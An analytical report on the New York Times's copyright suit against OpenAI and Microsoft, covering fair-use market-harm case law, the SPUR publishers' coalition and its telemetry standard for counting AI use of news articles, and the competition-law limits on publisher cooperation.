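### What the New York appeals court has decided

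Texaco's scientists had photocopied articles from scientific journals to keep for reference. Publishers already sold permission for this kind of copying through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees from companies and passes them on. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* that the copying was not fair use, and it counted the lost photocopying fees as harm. To avoid circularity, it counted only lost fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". The novelist's $50 would fail that test, since there is no market in permission for hostile reviews.

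*Texaco* binds Stein, and it helps publishers because the court gave weight to a working payment system. But the scientists used the photocopies much as any subscriber would use the journal. In later cases, the same court refused to count lost licence fees when the copier had a transformative purpose.

The Second Circuit wrote in *Castle Rock* (1998), a case about a *Seinfeld* trivia book, that copyright owners cannot close off transformative markets by "actually developing or licensing others to develop those markets". In *Bill Graham Archives* (2006), it let a publisher reproduce concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, and did not count the loss of the licence fee the owner had wanted as market harm. In *HathiTrust* (2014), authors argued that every book copied into a searchable library database was a lost chance to sell a licence for search. The court answered that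 this "theory of market harm does not work".

Under these decisions, a lost fee counts if the market is real or likely to develop and the use is not transformative. Judges decide whether a use is transformative under the first factor, so they can largely avoid circular reasoning. But this also makes evidence of licensing less useful to publishers. If Stein finds training highly transformative, the lost fee would not count even if there were many agreements like Amazon's. If he finds it not transformative at all, the publishers will be close to winning before he considers that evidence.

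Licensing evidence should matter most for uses in between. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled for Fox News against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let paying clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the service was somewhat transformative, but found that it had deprived Fox of licence revenue, because clients' payments showed that this kind of access was worth money. TVEyes was closer to retrieval than to training, because it found news for its clients and showed it to them. OpenAI would point out that TVEyes showed the broadcasts themselves, while ChatGPT mostly restates facts.

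### Rulings from other courts

Several more recent decisions deal with AI directly, but none binds Stein. The one most favourable to publishers comes from a dispute between two legal research companies.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages that the contractor's staff graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and Ross trained its system on the memos.

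The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left the fourth factor to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters had ever meant to license headnotes for AI training. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he found that Ross threatened both Westlaw's business and its opportunities to license data. He thought harm to a potential market for training data was enough, so Thomson Reuters did not have to show it was already selling licences.

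The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The decision came after the parties in the Times's case had filed their motions, and 13 days before the Times joined SPUR.

Reactions differed sharply. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), accused the court of doing "a disservice to fair use".

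The decision is probably less of a threat to OpenAI than the Copyright Alliance hopes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ross conceded at the June hearing that "at some level" users would see the two products as the same. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) lists other differences from the OpenAI case: Ross's system did not generate text, and headnotes involve relatively little creativity. The second difference favours the Times, since its articles have a better claim to protection than summaries of points of law.

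Both California judges who ruled on language models in 2025 rejected the argument based on lost licence fees. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that a market in training licences is "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria thought it did not matter whether such a market existed or was likely to develop, because authors had no legal right to monopolise it.

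Chhabria also expects most AI developers to have to pay for training material, but his reason is market dilution. In his view, authors cannot win by pointing to the lost licence fee, but if they win on another ground, developers will need licences anyway, so publishers can still end up with a licensing market.

In its May 2025 report, which does not bind courts, the US Copyright Office took a position between *Texaco* and the California rulings. It thought unlicensed training should weigh against fair use where licences are available or likely to be feasible, but saw no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing cannot be overcome. Under this approach, fair use would narrow as licensing became easier, so a project like SPUR could gradually change what the law requires.

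### The arguments before Stein

The fullest public arguments about lost fees are in the book authors' suit, which Stein is hearing alongside the Times's. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the news publishers appear to claim the same kind of harm.

The authors make their case in a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), signed by their lead counsel, Justin Nelson. They count more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between AI companies and content owners, and say that AI companies have spent well over $1 billion on books. OpenAI and Microsoft are among the buyers. The authors add that the Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licences were a factor in the *Texaco* decision, now sells licences for AI.

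The last point is persuasive because it lets them argue that the same organisation is again offering a practical way to pay. The $1 billion is less persuasive because it includes compensation for past training as well as new licences, and a company that pays to settle a claim may not be buying anything it wants. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, which concerned pirated books, may account for much of the total.

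OpenAI replies that the argument "assumes the conclusion" and that *Bill Graham* forbids it. It also denies that a workable market could develop. It trains its models on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens, so it argues that any one book is a tiny part of the data and that negotiating for it would cost far more than the book adds. OpenAI cites a 2014 New York ruling against a lawyer who wanted payment for court briefs in a legal database. The judge found no potential market because licensing lawyers' work one piece at a time would have been prohibitively expensive. OpenAI put off discussing its own licences, saying in a footnote that it would deal with them "in due course".

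Microsoft cites a 2026 decision from another appeals court, *Whyte Monkee v. Netflix*, for the point that a willingness to pay does not prove market harm. AI companies may have signed licences to avoid the expense and risk of lawsuits. David Buttle of SPUR has said much the same about Le Monde's contract with OpenAI. If he is right that OpenAI feared a lawsuit, the contract is poor evidence of what it would pay for news.

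Microsoft also objects that scattered agreements do not form a market that could supply everything a model needs. A developer would have to find and pay millions of authors, and nobody has a settled way to value a given piece of training data.

This objection is stronger against novelists than against the Times. The authors' motion concerns 194 books by many different writers. The Times owns about six million of the articles in its case, and one contract could cover them all, as Amazon's presumably covers much of the archive. A few dozen such contracts would license a large part of professional news in English. Negotiating costs are a real obstacle for a hyperlocal site, but not for the largest plaintiff.

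The objection that licensing everything would cost too much is harder to dismiss. According to Microsoft, publicly disclosed training sets ranged from 2 trillion tokens in 2023 to about 18 trillion by late 2024. If an average Times article has 1,000 tokens, the paper's six million articles contain 6 billion, which is 0.3% of the smaller figure and 0.03% of the larger. Amazon's reported payments of $20 million to $25 million a year would then be roughly $3 to $4 per article per year. At the same rate, 18 trillion tokens would cost $60 billion to $75 billion a year, or about a fifth of all private investment in AI in the United States in 2025.

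No developer would pay that much, but none would have to, because most text on the web is worth much less than a newspaper's archive and Amazon's fee also covers summaries and excerpts in its products. Still, the calculation suggests that the Amazon agreement is better evidence of a market in high-quality news than in training data generally. Whether that is enough depends on how Stein defines the market. Microsoft wants him to consider the entire training set, whereas the Second Circuit in *Texaco* considered the particular journals the scientists had copied.

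The U.S. Department of Justice suggests a different explanation for the licences in its footnote about selling access to live and paywalled material. A company may pay for a fast, reliable feed of new articles even if it could lawfully copy the same articles from the web. This gives publishers reason to expect that some of their business will survive, but it also weakens their legal argument, because a contract that covers both access and permission to copy does not show how much the permission was worth.

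The lost-fee argument is stronger for retrieval than for training. Perplexity's licence with Le Monde covers answers but not training, which shows that companies do buy this right separately. Retrieval is also less clearly transformative than training, which makes the rule in *HathiTrust* harder to apply. In its motion in the news cases, OpenAI (2026) argues that even widespread use of facts from public web pages does no harm that copyright recognises. That argument may defeat a claim over the facts in an answer, but it is weaker against a claim over the copies ChatGPT makes while producing the answer.

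### Could SPUR strengthen the Times's case?

The Times has not said that it would use SPUR as evidence, so what follows is analysis of how the argument might go.

SPUR could help the Times because it addresses two of Microsoft's complaints. A shared way of counting use would give buyers and sellers a basis for valuing articles, and common terms would reduce the cost of each contract. The Times could tell the court that dozens of publishers are building the kind of system that mattered in *Texaco*. Langer reported in July that the licensing intermediaries TollBit, Redpine and Monetization OS plan to build SPUR's first standard into their products.

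The comparison with *Texaco* is limited. The Copyright Clearance Center sold licences, so a company could pay it and continue copying, whereas SPUR sells nothing. SPUR designs a standard that a licensing market needs, but the standard does not show that anyone is buying licences. As of July, no leading AI developer had committed to using it.

The dates are another problem. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-3.5 in late 2021. SPUR began in February 2026, and the Times joined more than a month after all sides had asked for summary judgment. Parties cannot usually add evidence that late without the judge's permission. The Times could argue that the words "likely to be developed" refer to the future, and that SPUR confirms that such a market was already likely when OpenAI copied its work, but a court would prefer evidence from the time of the copying.

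The Times has some evidence of such a market. Researchers could license the New York Times Annotated Corpus for years before GPT-3. This shows that the Times was licensing its archive for language technology before OpenAI had a product to sell, but the licence excluded commercial work, so it does not prove that companies were buying news for commercial training.

SPUR's first standard also covers a different use of articles from the one in the training claim. Its five reported events all concern what happens when an AI system answers a question, and none records whether a company has trained a model on an article. The standard could therefore support an argument about a retrieval market, but it offers almost no support for one about a training market.

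SPUR's statements might help OpenAI. Its founders complained about the lack of common standards for permission and payment, and OpenAI could quote that as an admission that no efficient market existed. Buttle's prediction that a court ruling would force a licensing market into existence also implies that the market does not exist yet. The Times wrote neither statement, but it would have to explain both if it presented SPUR as proof of a working market.

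SPUR is therefore unlikely to affect Stein's decision on copying that happened years ago. It could matter more in a later lawsuit about articles that an AI company copies after 2026, particularly if large buyers have adopted the standard by then.

### If training and retrieval are both fair use

The losing side will probably appeal, so any ruling by Stein may not be final. Axios wrote that a win for OpenAI and Microsoft could be a "massive blow" to publishers' ability to control and charge for the use of their work.

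Even if AI companies could lawfully copy any page they can reach, publishers could still sell access, as the Justice Department says. A newspaper with a strong paywall could withhold articles until a company paid, and could offer a feed that delivered them within seconds of publication. A newspaper whose website is free to read would have much less to withhold unless it blocked crawlers. An individual AI answer could also still infringe copyright if it reproduced too much of an article.

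Direct deals would continue, but on worse terms for most sellers. AI companies would no longer pay extra for protection from lawsuits, at least in the United States. Publishers would still receive the guaranteed minimums in their existing contracts until those expired, and would then negotiate as suppliers of data. Amazon would have little reason to pay the Times again for training on articles it already had, but it might still want new ones promptly and in a convenient form.

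SPUR would have to rely on contracts and technology instead of copyright. Its members could make usage records a condition of access, but only if they were willing to cut off companies that refused. Many members also publish outside the United States, where fair use does not apply, and could still rely on their own countries' laws for copying that took place there.

### If only training is fair use

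The Wikimedia Foundation's brief supports this result, according to Rijo. AI companies could keep the models they have built but would need permission to copy articles in order to answer questions about the news.

The damages rules support Buttle's view that a US ruling against unlicensed retrieval would create a licensing market. If a company copied 100,000 different articles and a court awarded the $750 minimum for each, it would owe $75 million, at least three times what Amazon reportedly pays the Times in a year. The risk would also recur daily, because a company trains a given model once but needs new articles every day to answer questions about current events.

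The market might be smaller than Buttle hopes. Stein could forbid companies to copy whole pages but allow short search snippets, which OpenAI says are usually all that ChatGPT receives. An AI company could also license news from a single agency and lawfully report an election result or an earthquake in its own words, without buying from other publishers. Publishers would then compete to supply the same information, which would keep prices low. The Times would be in a better position with its investigations, reviews and exclusive reports, because AI companies have no cheap alternative to them.

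Direct deals would become more like Le Monde's contract with Perplexity. On renewal, Amazon might pay the Times less for training and more for excerpts. SPUR would gain most from this result, because its first standard counts what buyers would now have to license. A publisher paid by use would need records of that use, and an AI company would have a reason to keep them, because they could help it prove it had stayed within its licence.

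### If neither is fair use

If the publishers won completely, OpenAI and Microsoft would face damages for past training, and the minimum could be in the billions. They might not have to withdraw their models. The Justice Department told Stein that any order should go no further than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. A judge would also be reluctant to shut down a service with more than a billion users if money could compensate the publishers.

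AI companies would then need licences for future models, and would probably approach the largest owners first. The Times could ask for much more than it could before the ruling, and its Amazon agreement would give both sides a starting price. Small publishers would have the same legal rights, but negotiating with them one by one would still be expensive, so they would benefit most from a collective licence like the one the Copyright Clearance Center sells.

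SPUR is not ready for that task. Its first standard is meant to support payment by use, which suits training poorly because a developer may process an article only a few times but can profit from the resulting model for years. Publishers and AI companies would have to choose another basis for payment, such as a yearly fee for an archive or a fee for each new model. To check that a developer had paid for everything, a publisher would also need to know which articles were in the training data. The Times has spent nearly three years trying to establish this in court.

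## Can publishers measure how AI systems use their work?

A newspaper can see when an AI company's software visits its website, but not what the company does with the articles it copies. Only the AI company has records of that, so a publisher that charges by use has to rely on the company to count each use. SPUR's first standard, the Content Telemetry Standard, sets out what AI companies should count and how they should report the results. SPUR released version 1.0 on 2 October 2026, ten days before the Times joined.

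### What server logs miss

When a program requests a web page, the publisher's server logs the time, the page, the requesting machine's IP address and the name the program sends. A publisher can use this log to count visits by OpenAI's or Google's crawlers, provided the crawlers send their real names.

The log does not record uses that require no new request. An AI company may keep a copy of a page in its own storage, or cache, because reading the copy is faster and cheaper than fetching the page again. Langer pointed out that a model can use an article a thousand times from a copy the company fetched once, and the publisher's log will show a single visit, perhaps months old.

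An AI company may also get the text from somebody else. When ChatGPT relies on a snippet from Bing, for example, a newspaper's log shows at most an earlier visit by Microsoft's crawler. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* that Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, had complained about smaller suppliers, such as the scraping and grounding services Exa and Parallel. These services offer free credits, so a developer can get an article long before it could negotiate a licence. According to Digiday, some SPUR members have begun attacking their own sites as a scraper would, to find out which defences work.

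### From the June draft to version 1.0

SPUR published a draft on 12 June 2026 and took comments until 24 July. Version 1.0 keeps the draft's five events but covers images, video and audio as well as text. The fourth event, "displayed" in the draft, became "presented", which suits audio better. Springer said version 1.0 is also easier to combine with C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a media file.

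SPUR did not develop all of this alone. OpenAttribution, a not-for-profit that works on crediting sources in AI answers, has its own profile of the same underlying standard for online shopping. A profile is a set of extra rules for a particular group of users. OpenAttribution's documentation explains how the preview, version 0.1, works in practice, but version 1.0 may have changed some field names and rules.

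### The five events

Each event marks a point an article can reach while an AI system answers a question. The definitions below draw on OpenAttribution's *Glossary*, Digiday, and Tobitt's *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content* (2026).

1. Retrieved: the system obtains the article.
2. Grounded: the system places the article's text next to the user's question, as material for the answer.
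3. Cited: the answer refers to the article, for example with a link.
4. Presented: the user sees part of the article, such as an excerpt or a card beside the answer.
5. Engaged: the user does something with it, such as clicking the link, copying a passage or telling an AI agent to act on it.

Retrieval and grounding are easy to confuse. In an example from OpenAttribution, a system fetches 30 articles but loads only three into the model's working text, which counts as 30 retrievals and three groundings. Recording grounding matters to publishers because it includes articles that informed an answer but weren't credited. The list of core events in OpenAttribution's *Specifications* goes straight from retrieval to citation, and the group only later made grounding a full stage of its own.

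A grounding record still does not prove that the article influenced the answer. The model may have ignored it, or taken only one date from it. COUNTER, which sets academic publishers' rules for counting the use of online journals, has focused on content that goes into the final answer, leaving out content that a system only retrieved or considered, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy* (2026). Use in the answer is closer to what a publisher would want a customer to pay for, but it is much harder to establish. Although software can record exactly which articles it loaded, if three newspapers report the same election result and the system loads all three reports, nobody can say which one the model took the result from.

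The fourth event, presentation, is less clearly defined. In Tobitt's account of the draft, it occurs when a user sees a reference to the article, whereas OpenAttribution means that the content itself appeared in a card, sidebar or similar place. A link at the foot of an answer might therefore count as both a citation and a presentation under the first definition, but only as a citation under the second. A contract that paid for presentations would have to define the term.

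None of the five events records training, although the SPUR Coalition names training in its mission statement and mentions "model builders" in its announcement of version 1.0. A publisher's server could report a training crawler's visit as a retrieval, which would show that the AI company had a copy but not that it used the copy to train a model. OpenAttribution's separate standard for identifying AI agents has a field for the origin of training data, but companies may leave it empty.

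### What a record contains and where it goes

Every record includes what happened, when, and to which article. It normally identifies the article by its web address, though a permanent identifier such as a book's ISBN also works. OpenAttribution's sample grounding record, for a headphone review, adds three details: whether the text came from a cache, how many tokens the system loaded (4,200, or about 3,000 words), and the scope of the event. The scope in the sample is a session, meaning one whole conversation with a user, so a single record might cover answers to several questions.

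AI companies can tell publishers about a conversation at four levels of detail: the full text of the question and answer, a summary, a category for what the user wanted, or only which content was involved. Publishers would learn most from the full text, because it would show what people use their journalism to find out. But people type private things into chatbots, so AI companies have good reason to refuse to share it. The sample settings in the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile* call for only the lowest level.

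Records can come from four sources: the publisher's own server, a network such as Cloudflare or Fastly that delivers its pages, a marketplace that supplies licensed articles, and the AI system itself. The first three mainly detect retrievals. Only the AI system can report all five events, roughly as follows.

1. The system creates an identification number for the retrieval. If it fetches the page from the publisher, it can send the number with the request, and the publisher's server can put the same number in its own record.
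2. It reads a small file at a standard location on the publisher's website, which gives the address for reports. OpenAttribution advises keeping the result for at least an hour, to avoid looking it up for every question.
3. It sends a record for each event as the conversation proceeds.
4. A receiving service sorts the records and shows each publisher only its own. One answer may draw on several competing newspapers, so this keeps them from seeing one another's figures.

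Under SPUR's profile, an AI company would report each event separately and in real time to a destination the publisher chooses, so a monthly total would not comply.

The file on the publisher's website specifies where an AI company should send reports, but a licence is needed to make the company send them. The profile shows how a publisher can require reports in a machine-readable licence and set the minimum level of reporting it will accept. The lowest level covers retrievals only, the next adds grounding, and the highest, called "attribution", covers everything.

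The preview profile has only one grade of accreditation, "Compliant", and an AI company can earn it at any of the three levels. A company could therefore be compliant without ever reporting a grounded answer. A publisher that wants more information has to ask for it in the licence.

### One article in 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, an AI system fetches an article once, stores it, and uses it in 1,000 answers, each in a separate conversation. It cites the article in 400 of them and shows an excerpt in 250. Five users click through to the newspaper.

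| Event | What the publisher sees without telemetry | What it sees with full telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 1 visit by a crawler | 1 fetch and 999 reads of the stored copy |
| Grounded | Nothing | 1,000 answers |
| Cited | Nothing | 400 answers |
| Presented | Nothing | 250 answers |
| Engaged | Up to 5 visits from a chatbot | 5 clicks |

Telemetry shows the publisher that the article helped answer 1,000 questions, 600 of them without credit, and that one user in 200 clicked. Without this data, the publisher might reasonably conclude that the article was worth almost nothing to the AI company.

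At one cent per unit, the article would earn one cent if the licence charged by fetch, $10 if it charged by grounded answer and five cents if it charged by click. Because nobody would really charge the same for a fetch as for a click, suppose the two sides set the prices so that this article earns $10 in each case, then apply those prices to a live report about a storm. The storm report keeps changing, so the AI system fetches it 20 times. The system also uses the report in 200 answers and sends the newspaper 20 readers.

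| Price | First article | Storm report |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per fetch | $10 | $200 |
| 1 cent per grounded answer | $10 | $2 |
| $2 per click | $10 | $40 |

The unit of payment also changes an AI company's incentives. If it pays per fetch, it can reduce its bill by keeping old copies for longer, though its answers will be less current. If it pays per click, the publisher earns least when the answer most fully replaces the article. If 200 of the 1,000 users in the first case would otherwise have visited the newspaper's site, the newspaper lost 195 visits. At two cents per visit, that is $3.90, less than it would earn at one cent per grounded answer.

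Grounded answers measure use better than fetches or clicks do, so they are the best of these units for a licence that covers retrieval. They are still a crude measure, because a newspaper whose article supplied the whole answer would earn the same as one whose article the model didn't use.

"Retrieved" needs a careful definition too. According to Langer, the draft counts reading a cached copy as a retrieval. Under that definition, a contract that charged $10 per retrieval would cost the AI company $10,000 for the first article instead of $10.

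### The buyer does the counting

A publisher can check a retrieval if the AI system fetched the page directly. The publisher's server and the AI system each report the fetch under the same number, and a receiving service matches the two reports. In the example, this confirms one retrieval. The other 999 used the stored copy, so the publisher's server has no record of them.

The publisher has no such check on the later events. Langer reports that, by the draft's own account, four of the five events have no independent observer. A digital signature on each record would prove which company sent it, but not that the record was true or that the company had sent every record.

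Clicks are a partial exception, since they bring the user to the publisher's site. The preview lets an AI system attach a short-lived code to an outgoing link. If both sides have agreed to this, the publisher can use the code to connect the visit with the conversation it came from. Copying a passage inside the chatbot leaves no such trace.

The grounded answer is therefore the best unit for payment, but a publisher cannot check the count. If the AI company reported 900 grounded answers instead of 1,000, the publisher would lose a dollar without knowing it. This could happen even if the company were honest, because a software fault could drop records or its engineers could decide that a short snippet doesn't count as an article.

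David Buttle, SPUR's project lead, does not dispute the weakness. He told Langer that publishers should negotiate the right to audit AI companies' records, and that intermediaries between buyers and sellers could do the checking for them. He expects accurate figures to benefit both sides as the market develops, and points to online advertising, where fraud was widespread but shrank as independent verification became routine.

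Audit rights are the most convincing part of his answer. Publishers and record labels have long paid royalties based on sales figures they report themselves, and contracts give authors and musicians the right to inspect the accounts. An audit clause would also spare a publisher much of the litigation the Times has gone through to get usage records from OpenAI. But a publisher needs a contract first, and auditors are expensive. A local newspaper that earned a few hundred dollars a year from AI answers could not justify hiring one.

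Publishers could also test the reports. A newspaper could ask a chatbot questions about its obscure articles, note each time an answer cited one, and check whether a matching record arrived. If the company was leaving out 10% of citations at random, the chance that 30 test citations would all appear in the reports is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, so that many citations would usually expose the gap. The test works poorly for uncited use, because the tester cannot tell from an answer which articles the system loaded. A company that recognised the tester's account could also report that account's citations more carefully than others.

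The comparison with advertising is weaker than Buttle suggests. An independent firm can often observe an advertisement by running its own code on the page where it appears. Grounding happens on the AI company's servers, where outsiders can't observe it unless the company gives them access. An intermediary that supplied an article would know it had been delivered, but not how often the company used it afterwards. Advertisers also wanted an honest count because they were paying for fake views, whereas an AI company that licenses articles does the counting itself and pays less if it counts low.

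SPUR released version 1.0 before it had settled how anyone would verify most of the data. It expects other companies to build the auditing tools, and it has set up a technical committee on "auditing and evidencing", with its first meeting scheduled for 15 October. FuzeBox AI (2026), which SPUR named as a founding co-author of the committee, announced that the group would define how publishers can independently confirm AI companies' reports.

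Langer concludes that, until someone verifies the figures, they are "directional intelligence, not invoice-grade truth". That is fair, but rough figures would still be a large improvement for a publisher that now has none. In the example, a report of 900 answers would be wrong by 10%, while a publisher with only its server log would infer that the AI company used the article once.

### Who has agreed to send records

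Three start-ups, TollBit, Redpine and Monetization OS, plan to build the standard into their products. They help publishers license their work or manage automated visitors. They can report what passes through their own systems, but they do not run the chatbots. Microsoft and Fastly attended a feedback event in London, but attending did not commit them to adopting the standard.

No leading AI company had agreed to adopt the standard when SPUR released version 1.0. SPUR wants about 20 members on its new Licensing Advisory Board and invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join, but none of the five had confirmed by early October. Google said it "frequently" engages with SPUR and similar groups, and the other four did not respond to Digiday's questions. Springer said OpenAI knew of the standard but had "by no means" commented on it. SPUR is also planning trials with technology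 and AI companies that he did not name.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun to offer publishers usage reports, and Google is testing payments for publishers' contributions to AI answers. These reports may be useful, and publishers can get them without waiting for SPUR. But they let each company decide what to count, which Rebecca Grossman-Cohen said the Times wanted to avoid when it joined. They also give the companies a reason to delay adopting SPUR's version, since the companies can say they already report usage.

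*Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) compared SPUR's plan with the DVD. Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the encryption on the discs, so manufacturers had to accept the studios' terms if they wanted their players to show Hollywood films. Sweeting thinks SPUR is right to try for similar control but may be too late, because AI companies have already built their products and shaped their users' habits. The encryption also stopped unlicensed players from showing the films, at least until somebody broke it, whereas an AI company can read an open web page whether or not it reports to SPUR.

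Sweeting suggests that AI companies might adopt the standard if they feared lawsuits or if governments required it. The fear of lawsuits depends heavily on whether courts require licences for retrieval.

### Charging before the fetch

SPUR's standard covers what happens after an AI system has obtained an article. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP) that are mainly about managing bots and charging for content before a crawler takes it, according to Digiday. Publishers run SPUR and its standard is about journalism, while the Tech Lab serves the wider advertising industry.

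Since July 2025, websites using Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service have been able to charge AI crawlers when they request a page. The website answers the request with the code 402, which means "payment required", and the crawler can then pay or leave without the page. PPC Land's *Publishers rally against AI scraping at IAB Tech Lab summit* describes the service as an earlier effort in the same field.

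A publisher that charges this way does not have to trust the AI company's count, because every request passes through a system working on the publisher's behalf. But the publisher learns nothing about later use. In the invented example, it would collect one payment whether the article helped with 1,000 answers or none. It could set a high price for that single fetch, but it would have to guess the number of answers in advance.

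A publisher could combine the two approaches by charging a small fee for each fetch, which it can verify, and a further fee for each grounded answer, which it would have to audit. CoMP's stage also matters to SPUR because an AI company that can take articles freely has little need to report how it uses them. SPUR's members will therefore need more than robots.txt to keep crawlers out.

### What the Times could ask for in its next licence

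The Times could use part of the standard without any AI company's help by having its own servers report crawler visits in the common format. That would standardize its records but wouldn't add much new information. The larger benefits depend on its next contract, whether that is a deal with a second buyer or a renewal with Amazon.

At the invented price of one cent per grounded answer, Amazon's reported fee of $20 million to $25 million would buy 2 billion to 2.5 billion answers a year, or roughly 5.5 million to 7 million a day. The flat fee is better for the Times than payment per answer at this price if Amazon's products use Times articles less often than that, but the Times is undercharging if they use them more often. Before the renewal talks, the Times would need a count of grounded answers to know which is the case.

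In those talks the Times could refer to SPUR's standard for the format of the records, which would save its lawyers and Amazon's engineers some work. Several points would still need wording of their own:

- The buyer should report at the "attribution" level, because a company can comply with the preview profile while reporting only retrievals.
- The contract should say whether a cached read counts as a retrieval, whether a snippet from a search index counts as grounding, and whether the parties count answers or conversations.
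- The Times should be able to audit the buyer's records, and the buyer should pay for the audit if it has undercounted by more than an agreed margin.
- The buyer should guarantee a minimum payment, in case the count proves unreliable.

The first few months of records would probably be more useful for planning than for billing. Springer describes the data as a starting point for licensing discussions. The Times could find out, for example, whether AI systems rely more on its recipes, product reviews or investigations, and then license each separately at a different price.

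SPUR's standard has no format for listing the articles a company used to train a model, so a contract would need a separate clause on training that includes a right to inspect the training data.

Most SPUR members could not get an AI company to accept all of these terms. The Times has a better chance, and once a company has built the reporting system for one large publisher, it could send the same kind of records to others at little extra cost. The Times could help by publishing its reporting clause for other members to copy. Also telling them the price it got could create problems under competition law.

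## How far may rival publishers act together?

If the Times told other publishers what Amazon pays it, and they all agreed to ask for the same, a court could treat them as a cartel. They would be much safer agreeing on how AI companies should report their use of articles. SPUR mostly avoids the risk because it writes standards and each member negotiates its own price.

The members have commercial reasons for this too, because several can already get deals on their own. Douglas McCabe of the Guardian told the Marseille congress that members needed to agree only on first principles and "quite simple stuff", Tobitt reported. They would struggle to agree on much more, since the October recruits alone include a French financial news site, a British think tank and the consumer site Money Saving Expert, according to Granger.

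SPUR said at its launch that it would try to form a view on how publishers should charge, for example per crawl or per answer, but would not set prices (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*).

### Who runs SPUR

The SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions* describes the coalition as a non-profit project whose founders had paid all its costs so far, with membership fees to follow. The Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards* reports that in August 2026 the coalition had almost 60 members and was still setting itself up as a legal entity.

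SPUR has four classes of member. Founding members pay the highest fees and sit on the board. Standard members are ordinary publishers, such as The Globe and Mail in Canada and Ringier in Switzerland. Associate members pay a nominal fee, either because they are small or want to show support without a full commitment. Affiliates are mostly trade bodies, whose own members can benefit when they join. For example, the 33 agencies in the European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA) get discounted SPUR membership, according to EANA's *European Alliance of News Agencies Joins the SPUR Coalition as Affiliate Member* (2026). SPUR's published answers don't include fee amounts or voting rules.

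The Times is probably a standard member without a board seat. Tobitt did not name it among the founding members in October, and it is not on the board list that Owen (2026) gave on 18 November in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*. That list consists of the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph, the BBC, Sky News, Mediahuis, the Associated Press and the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT. Six of the eight are British. The list may be incomplete, since it also omits CMA Media, which joined "at board level" in June. Without a seat, the Times can help develop SPUR's standards, but other publishers appear to have the final say.

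Members promise little in public. SPUR calls its standards "recommended" and says members keep "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". A member could sign a contract with an AI company that reports nothing. This freedom weakens the coalition in negotiations but helps keep it legal.

### What competition law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, especially price-fixing between competitors, as automatically illegal. In those cases, the plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants cannot argue that their price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, asking how much market power the group has and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. A private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses.

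British and EU law make a similar distinction between agreements that restrict competition by their object and those that restrict it by their effect. The British rule is in the Competition Act 1998. The EU rule is in Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, and it matters to Mediahuis and any other member selling in Europe. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

A shared reporting format carries little risk under any of these laws. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally causes no problem if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. SPUR took public comments on its draft and leaves adoption to each company. It does less well on participation, because publishers hold every board seat and AI companies can only advise. A format could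 still do harm if it were so expensive to implement that only the largest AI companies could afford to license news.

Members could also share a model contract, but some clauses affect the price without stating one. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that an agreement among beer wholesalers in Fresno, California, to stop giving shops short-term interest-free credit was illegal in itself. The wholesalers had not agreed what to charge for beer, but free credit is worth money. A model clause that defines a grounded answer or lets a publisher audit the records is probably safe if members may change it. An agreement by all members to require payment in advance would be much closer to the beer case. SPUR could publish a comparison of charging per crawl and per answer at fairly low risk, but an agreement not to sell by the crawl would limit how members compete on price.

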